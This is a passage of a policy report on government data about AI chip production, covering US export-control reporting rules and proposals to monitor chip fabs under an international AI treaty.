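TSMC and Samsung both replied to the Commerce Department's request for data but left out information about their customers. TSMC had said beforehand that it would not disclose "sensitive information, especially related to our customers" (Verdict). Samsung cited its contracts and said it had consulted the department first (BNN Bloomberg, *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*). The department had warned that it might make disclosure compulsory if the answers were poor (Just Auto, *US threatens compulsory chip data release*), and the commerce secretary had mentioned using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

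The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chipmaker. It published industry-wide figures, such as a rise of up to 17% in median demand between 2019 and 2021. These figures helped describe the shortage but don't show who was getting the chips.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

A foundry doesn't always know what it is making. A customer can describe an AI processor as something weaker, or order modest dies and have another company combine them in a powerful package. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, which would help it to judge what the chip can do. (Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through intermediaries.)

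The rule, which took effect in January 2025, presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry shows otherwise. The foundry can overcome this presumption if the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". Otherwise, the original rule required the foundry or an approved packager to package the chip and attest that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

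BIS estimates the number of transistors on a die by multiplying its area by the density that the process allows. If a process fits 100 million transistors on each square millimetre, a 100 mm² phone processor has 10 billion, well under the limit, while an 814 mm² die like the H100's has 81 billion and exceeds it. A 200 mm² die has 20 billion and is under the limit alone, but a package containing two of them is over it, so a foundry that knows only the die can't tell whether the packaged chip will pass.

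The quarterly reporting duty covers far fewer chips than the presumption does. Foundries report only on authorized designers, which are companies from Taiwan or certain partner countries that aren't themselves on BIS's list of approved companies. For each one, the foundry sends BIS a customer-vetting form and the names and quantities of the restricted chips it sold that quarter. The form covers warning signs such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. Reports are due about a month after the quarter ends.

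With those figures for Nvidia, an analyst would no longer need to divide revenue by an estimated price. But foundries don't have to report on approved designers, and Nvidia is one of the 33 companies on the original list. AMD, Amazon and Google's parent company are on it too, so the reports leave out all four designers that Epoch AI tracks. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek are also approved. Alchip wasn't on the original list, so some Trainium chips might appear in the reports if Alchip counts as their designer.

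The reports will probably cover even fewer designers in 2027. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for designers from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer can be authorized only for the 180 days after it applies for approval. Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry can stop reporting on it.

For much of 2025 and 2026, it was also unclear how much force the presumption had. It worked together with a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, another January 2025 regulation, but BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule requires a licence anywhere in the world when a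 foundry or packager transfers certain advanced chips designed by a company that is neither approved nor authorized. It also removes some ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer is based. An Israeli designer, for example, can't be authorized and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it.

### Licences for chips and tools

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company that wants to sell H200-class chips to China to report how many units of the product it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, a figure the company doesn't publish. The company must also show that the exports won't divert foundry capacity from American customers, and list any intended cloud users from China and seven other places.

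BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year under this policy, which would give it new figures about twice a week if they arrived evenly. But each application gives a total only for the product it covers, and the policy excludes Blackwell chips as powerful as the B200. Nvidia also has little reason to file new applications now that it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

The November 2026 rule extends controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, 750 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts, and the satellite classifier missed every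 data centre in that size range.

Most of the new records will stay with companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain and keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. BIS can use those records in an investigation, but it won't automatically have a list of every data centre's users.

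The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts American-owned recipients if the exporter reports the transaction, so BIS should learn about those shipments as well as the licensed ones. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Together, the two sources could show how many GPUs stay in Malaysia, which trade statistics can't.

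Licence applications for chipmaking tools can also fill a gap in customs data by naming the buyer. American controls cover many foreign-made tools too. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the December 2024 rules can apply to a foreign-made machine if it contains any American chip, and that BIS presumes every chipmaking tool contains one.

Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023, and the Netherlands controls ASML's advanced lithography machines. Taiwan requires permits for controlled exports to Huawei and SMIC, which it added to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. South Korea controls transfers of chip technology that it considers vital to the nation. All these systems give governments records of particular sales or transfers, but none produces a regular count of the AI chips leaving TSMC's fabs or the HBM leaving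 SK Hynix's.

### Subsidies, the Intel stake and supply monitoring

The CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories, gives the Commerce Department information through contracts. A company that accepts an award must limit its expansion in China and other countries of concern for ten years, and notify Commerce of significant plans to expand there. Commerce pays large awards in stages as companies reach construction and production milestones, so it should have better evidence of whether a subsidised fab has its tools than satellite images provide. A milestone for the fab as a whole wouldn't show whose chips it is making.

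In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, mostly in return for subsidies it had already promised. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat or information rights. The government can ask Intel's managers questions, as any large shareholder can, but the stake doesn't entitle it to see Intel's customer list.

Under the EU Chips Act, once EU governments have declared a semiconductor crisis, the European Commission can require companies to report their production capacity and current disruptions. It can fine those that don't comply up to €300,000, though a company with a valuable secret might prefer to pay. In normal times, the Commission and member states monitor supply using public data and companies' voluntary answers. The Commission consulted on a revision of the law in late 2025. The most useful change for tracking AI chips would be a duty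 to report in normal times, although few AI processors are made in European fabs.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cannot compel companies to report, but it has worked on common categories for semiconductor data. Without them, two governments that ask for "capacity" can get different figures. One might get the number of wafers a fab could process with all its planned tools, and the other the number it processed last month.

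### What compulsory data would settle about Broadcom

Anthropic's $10 billion order for TPUs, which outsiders couldn't attribute for three months, shows which records a government would need.

If the foundry rule had covered Broadcom, TSMC would have reported the product and the number sold each quarter. But TSMC deals only with Broadcom, so it might not know which TPUs will go to Google and which to Anthropic. A government would also need Broadcom to report units by final customer. Broadcom would have to report its orders too, because TSMC's quarterly report would cover only chips already made and sold.

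Epoch AI estimates that between 261,000 and 628,000 TPUs shipped in early 2026. TSMC's report of quantities by chip model would replace that range with a count, and Broadcom's report would show how many went to Google and how many to Anthropic. Neither report would show how many of the chips were used to train AI models.

### Objections and replies

Chipmakers mainly object that the data are trade secrets. A competitor that knew TSMC's yields and each customer's orders could use them to set prices or win business. Governments can reply that they already handle such material and can publish totals instead of individual answers, as Commerce did after the 2021 request. But totals offer little protection in such a concentrated industry. If TSMC has 90% of advanced logic capacity, publishing a world total would nearly reveal TSMC's own figure. Governments would have to keep the data confidential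 or delay publication for a long time.

Samsung and TSMC have another reason to be cautious about reporting to the US government, which now owns part of their competitor Intel. Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea had already resisted its 2021 request for supply chain data, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Foundries might more readily accept reporting to their own governments, which would then share agreed figures, but this would be slower.

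A company's promises of confidentiality to its customers are a weaker reason to refuse a compulsory request than to refuse a voluntary one. Samsung couldn't easily break its contracts to answer a voluntary questionnaire, but confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires. The foundry rule avoids much of the problem by making disclosure a condition of business. A designer counts as authorized only if it has agreed to give the foundry the information BIS wants.

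Customers might also move to a foundry with fewer obligations. Moving from TSMC to Samsung wouldn't exempt them from the American rules, which cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. SMIC has too little advanced capacity to take many large customers. The rules can still hurt individual suppliers. After the November rule narrowed the route through approved packagers, 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported fears that it would hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies.

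Governments may not be able to enforce the rules they write, and this is the hardest objection to answer. BIS extended the deadline for designers partly to give itself more time to process applications, and it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Its authority over rented computing power could also be challenged. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to change the law.

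A reporting duty is easier to enforce when it covers facts the company can check itself. BIS chose process node as a test because a foundry always knows which process it used. A foundry can also count the wafers it ships, and a packager can count finished packages. But a foundry reporting its customer's real owners has to rely much more on what the customer says.

### Data held and data analysed

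A government may not use the figures it receives. BIS could have Nvidia's count of H200s shipped in the United States but no estimate of the country's total computing power, because someone would still have to add Blackwells, TPUs and Trainiums from other sources. The records are also spread across offices, with BIS holding export licences and foundry reports, another part of the Commerce Department managing CHIPS Act awards, and customs officers collecting import declarations.

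Each set also uses its own units. Licence applications may count chips, the remote-access threshold uses processing performance, and a fab's milestones may be in wafers. To combine them, officials would need estimates of yield and packages per wafer, as outside analysts do, although officials could ask manufacturers for the true values.

Outsiders usually can't tell how much of this work a government has done. Kessler's figure for Huawei, for example, came without an explanation. An official figure deserves extra weight only when there is some sign of how officials reached it.

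A government could improve on public estimates by collecting a few confidential figures from companies. TSMC's quarterly output of 3 nm wafers would replace a count that depends on an assumed price. Figures such as Nvidia's unit sales by model and Broadcom's by customer would correct the estimates that cause the largest errors. A small team could check all of these every quarter.

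## Proposals to monitor chip production under an international agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would each want proof that the others were complying. Several researchers think chip factories are the easiest place to get that proof, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and few factories can make them. Shavit (2023) wrote in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nm or below. Inspectors at those sites could count every AI chip as it was made, whereas they would have to find data centres before inspecting them.

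### How well the premises hold

The supply chain for American-designed AI chips is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this makes production monitoring feasible, citing *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry and colleagues (2024). Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, think only two or three plants support the 5 nm process used for most AI chips.

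Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, but it isn't a party to agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan still accepts inspections of its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and they suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

Packaging may become harder to monitor. Shavit warned in 2023 that the plants that cut and package wafers were less concentrated than the fabs. That mattered little while TSMC packaged nearly all high-end AI chips on its CoWoS lines, but DIGITIMES expects other companies to package about 3.7 million accelerators in 2027.

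Inspectors also have to be able to recognise AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that today's AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and circuits for multiplying matrices. A rule based on HBM alone would already miss Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide today. This claim is harder to test, but it is probably right for a plant like TSMC's. A more likely problem is known fabs whose output outsiders can't measure, like the Shenzhen plants that SemiAnalysis links to Huawei.

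Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that the IAEA's original nuclear inspection system focused on facilities that countries had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger version.

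### Measures, from watching for fabs to closing them

The table lists the measures from least to most intrusive. The grades in the last column come from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). "High" means there is no technical obstacle, and "medium" means the measure would need significant work before it could be used. The grade for chain of custody is the paper's grade for tracking chip shipments, and the grade for production caps is its grade for fab inspections.

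| Measure | What it would establish | Main weakness | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for new fabs | That a large factory exists | Doesn't show what the factory makes | High |
| Accounting for tools and materials | A ceiling on what a country can produce | Misses diverted and home-made tools | Medium |
| Chain of custody | Who holds each chip | Theft in transit; working chips reported as scrap | High |
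| Inspectors and cameras in fabs | How many chips a fab makes, and which kind | Needs the host country's consent | Medium |
| Production caps | A limit on new computing power | Chips get faster, so a cap on their number isn't enough | Medium |
| Shutdown | That a fab makes nothing | Stops phone and PC chips too | High |

Shavit suggests that governments could detect new fabs by tracking the supply of lithography machines. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that an inspector could calculate a fab's maximum chip output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Floor area gives a very loose limit, because a new plant may have room for far more tools than it contains, as TSMC's Zhunan packaging plant did in 2023.

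Counting machines gives a tighter limit, but a treaty would have to cover older tools as well as ASML's EUV machines, because SMIC makes Huawei's processors without EUV. Scher and colleagues' definition of manufacturing equipment includes deposition, etching, testing and packaging tools. Applying that definition to China would be difficult if companies there have diverted as much imported equipment as SemiAnalysis suspects.

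#### Chain of custody

In Shavit's scheme, monitoring starts on the fab's production line and continues through cutting, packaging and sale. If anything goes missing, the last holder is responsible. When a chip reaches its final owner, a directory that all the governments trust links its unique ID to that owner. Owners must report resales and damaged chips, and inspectors check the directory by asking to see chips chosen at random.

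A fab operator could cheat by understating its yield. Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers, each with 60 dies the size of an H100's, and reports that 60% of the dies work. Inspectors would expect 36,000 processors. If 65% actually work, the operator has another 3,000 that aren't in the directory.

Inspectors could prevent this by counting every die, good or bad, and watching the operator destroy the rejects. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for finished chips, which count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. The extra processors would also need memory and packaging, so the treaty covers HBM fabs, packaging, testing and assembly as well as logic fabs.

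#### Resident inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the closest precedent for stationing inspectors at factories. It allowed inspections for 13 years at sites that had made the banned missiles. Inspectors at the gates could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it, but they couldn't enter the site.

Inspections at the gate would work badly for a fab because one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which holds 900 working H100 processors at a 60% yield. Inspectors would probably have to watch the production line. Shavit proposes continuous video of key machines, and the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites.

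#### Caps and shutdown

Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips are made each year. The limit would allow countries to replace old chips and expand modestly.

Even a cap that let production replace old chips could mean a steep cut. If recent growth continues, the world may have about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If chips last five years, replacing them would take 10.6 million H100-equivalents a year, about a third of what designers would sell in 2026 on the same trend. The cap would have to limit computing power as well as the number of chips, because replacing a million H100s with a million B200s would more than double their computing power.

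Barnett and colleagues also describe a Chip Production Moratorium, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. They argue that rival states could easily verify the pause, since this would only require checking that fabs had stopped.

That is true only if fabs stop completely. In 2025 most advanced logic wafers went into other products, so closing every advanced fab would halt those products too. If the fabs kept making phone chips, inspectors would have to check that they weren't also making AI chips. Halting HBM production and CoWoS packaging would be better targeted, since AI chips use most of both, but it would still miss chips like the 950PR.

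### Where the proposals differ

Proposals differ on how much a treaty should rely on monitoring chip production. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips and their supply chain rather than depending on finding secret data centres. One reason is that better distributed training methods could let many small sites act as one large one, and a search limited to huge buildings would miss them.

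*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how chips are used. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chip, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An exact count of chips wouldn't replace these layers, because it can't show what a chip is computing. But if a country has hidden chips, inspectors can't attach devices to them, and only the layers that rely on people are likely to find them.

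Shavit's proposal combines the two approaches. Governments would use the directory to choose chips for inspection, and each chip would keep a log of its activity for inspectors to read. Fab monitoring would also confirm that new chips had the logging features. Barnett and colleagues give checks on such built-in features their lowest readiness grade, which means that not even a working prototype of these checks exists.

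In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including most of those above. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips inside the monitoring system, and finding hidden chips that already exist. Of the 34 types of measure they list, 15 address the first task, the most of any task. Six of the eight proposals would track chip production and seven would keep a register of chip locations, but only three include fab inspections and two include production caps.

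### What happens as the limits fall

Four of the eight proposals limit training compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be legal under the highest limit but exceed the lowest by a factor of 500. Three of the four also require monitoring or a licence for hardware above a set size, which ranges from 16 to about 1,000 H100s.

The limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster comes from Scher and colleagues. They calculate that a cluster of this size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where their proposed treaty starts to require approval for a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans training runs.

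Better algorithms would shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would be 27 times lower, so 16 H100s could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. The limit would then have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

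Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking new chips loses much less effectiveness than searching for hidden ones as limits fall. Inspectors can follow a chip from the fab whether the limit is 100,000 chips or 100. A lower limit makes it easier to steal enough chips in transit, and makes a covert fab more feasible because it can be smaller. But the fab would still be larger than the data centre it was meant to supply, so they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. They think open methods work down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000.

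If efficiency improves threefold each year, work that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. Monitoring that could detect every dangerous site when a treaty began might therefore miss some within a few years.

The comparison between the tasks is more reliable than the figure of 10,000, which is based on one small satellite test. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

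The proposals base their case for chip tracking on the structure of the supply chain rather than on a trial. A pilot in which inspectors tried to account for every die at one fab would be a much better test of whether tracking works.

### Chips the system would miss

Monitoring production does not cover chips already sold. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium, if started soon enough, might delay dangerous AI by decades even without control of existing chips. But by the end of 2026 the world may have more than seven times as much AI computing power as at the end of 2024, so a moratorium would now achieve less.

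The same three authors helped write the later draft treaty, which takes the stricter view that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new ones soon outnumber them. If countries declared 99% of 53 million H100-equivalents, 530,000 would remain hidden, enough to match Grok 4's training run in under a month.

The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it to a declared site and register it. Governments could use sales records, mandatory reporting and interviews with data-centre technicians. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if new chips can't escape monitoring, each country needs to do this search only once, when it joins.

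Hidden chips would also wear out, though probably too slowly to solve the problem. If a fifth of them failed each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the surviving chips could do 2.4 times as much useful work as the whole stock did the year before.

Ordinary chips are harder to deal with because, as Scher and colleagues admit, no clear line separates them from AI chips. Their limit therefore applies to a cluster's total computing power, whatever chips it contains. But production monitoring has to start before anyone knows which cluster a chip will join, and their draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. Shavit would exempt data-centre chips bought by individuals as long as these purchases remain a small fraction of sales.

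If algorithms kept improving, home computers could eventually become powerful enough for the AI development the agreement would restrict. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the AI research they want to restrict. This is the most contentious part of their plan, but without it or a similar measure, chip controls would become less effective every year.

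### Withdrawal, sovereignty and trade secrets

A country could join a treaty, build fabs with imported equipment and then leave. Scher and colleagues therefore propose stricter rules for fabs than for chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, with tracking, because chips last only a few years. Every member of the governing council would have to approve sales of manufacturing equipment, and the council would consider the risk that the buyer might withdraw. Production caps would also keep a country from stockpiling chips before it left.

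These rules would do less to restrain the United States and China, because each would have a veto on the council and already has fabs. The main safeguard is that their chips would be in known places, so other countries could detect a violation early and try to disable the sites. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the supply chain. A country that left the agreement could then need a decade or more to rebuild them. They rejected this option because it would also end safe uses of AI and because they think monitoring can work.

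Inspectors inside a fab could learn about yields, processes and customers. TSMC and Samsung wouldn't share even customer data with the US government in 2021, so they would surely resist inspectors from a rival country. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only enough access to verify compliance. To count production, inspectors might see how many wafers and packages move between stages but not the machines' settings. Customers' identities would be harder to hide, because chain of custody depends on knowing who receives each chip.

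Shavit responds to concerns about sovereignty by arguing that the system depends on continuing consent, so it doesn't force any country to take part. A government can therefore expel inspectors at any time. The expulsion would at least warn other countries, and Baker and colleagues note that they could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

Baker argues that governments have accepted comparable intrusions before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. But those governments feared nuclear war, and Baker acknowledges that they currently give AI security a much lower priority. Chipmakers might cooperate for commercial reasons. Shavit suggests that they could regain markets closed by export controls if governments could verify how buyers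 used the chips.

### What exists without a treaty

Public estimates are far too rough for these proposals. The draft treaty needs a register accurate to within 16 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's low and high estimates of TPUs shipped in early 2026 differ by 367,000 chips. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 600,000 chips. Even an exact production total wouldn't show where the chips went, and analysts have found addresses for only about 15% of the world's AI computing power.

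Outsiders can contribute most to the measures at the top and bottom of the table. They can spot a new fab under construction, and Barnett and colleagues think satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm a shutdown. The measures in between require access to factories or company records.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The reporting rules in force in late 2026 cover some of the information a treaty would need, such as the destinations of certain exported chips. But governments wrote these rules for export control, and none gives foreign inspectors access to a fab or creates a shared register of chips.

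Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty in stages. Nuclear arms control developed similarly. Baker found that each of the strongest inspection systems had followed a weaker one, and that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For chips, governments could take a modest first step by exchanging production totals and letting each other check them at one or two fabs.
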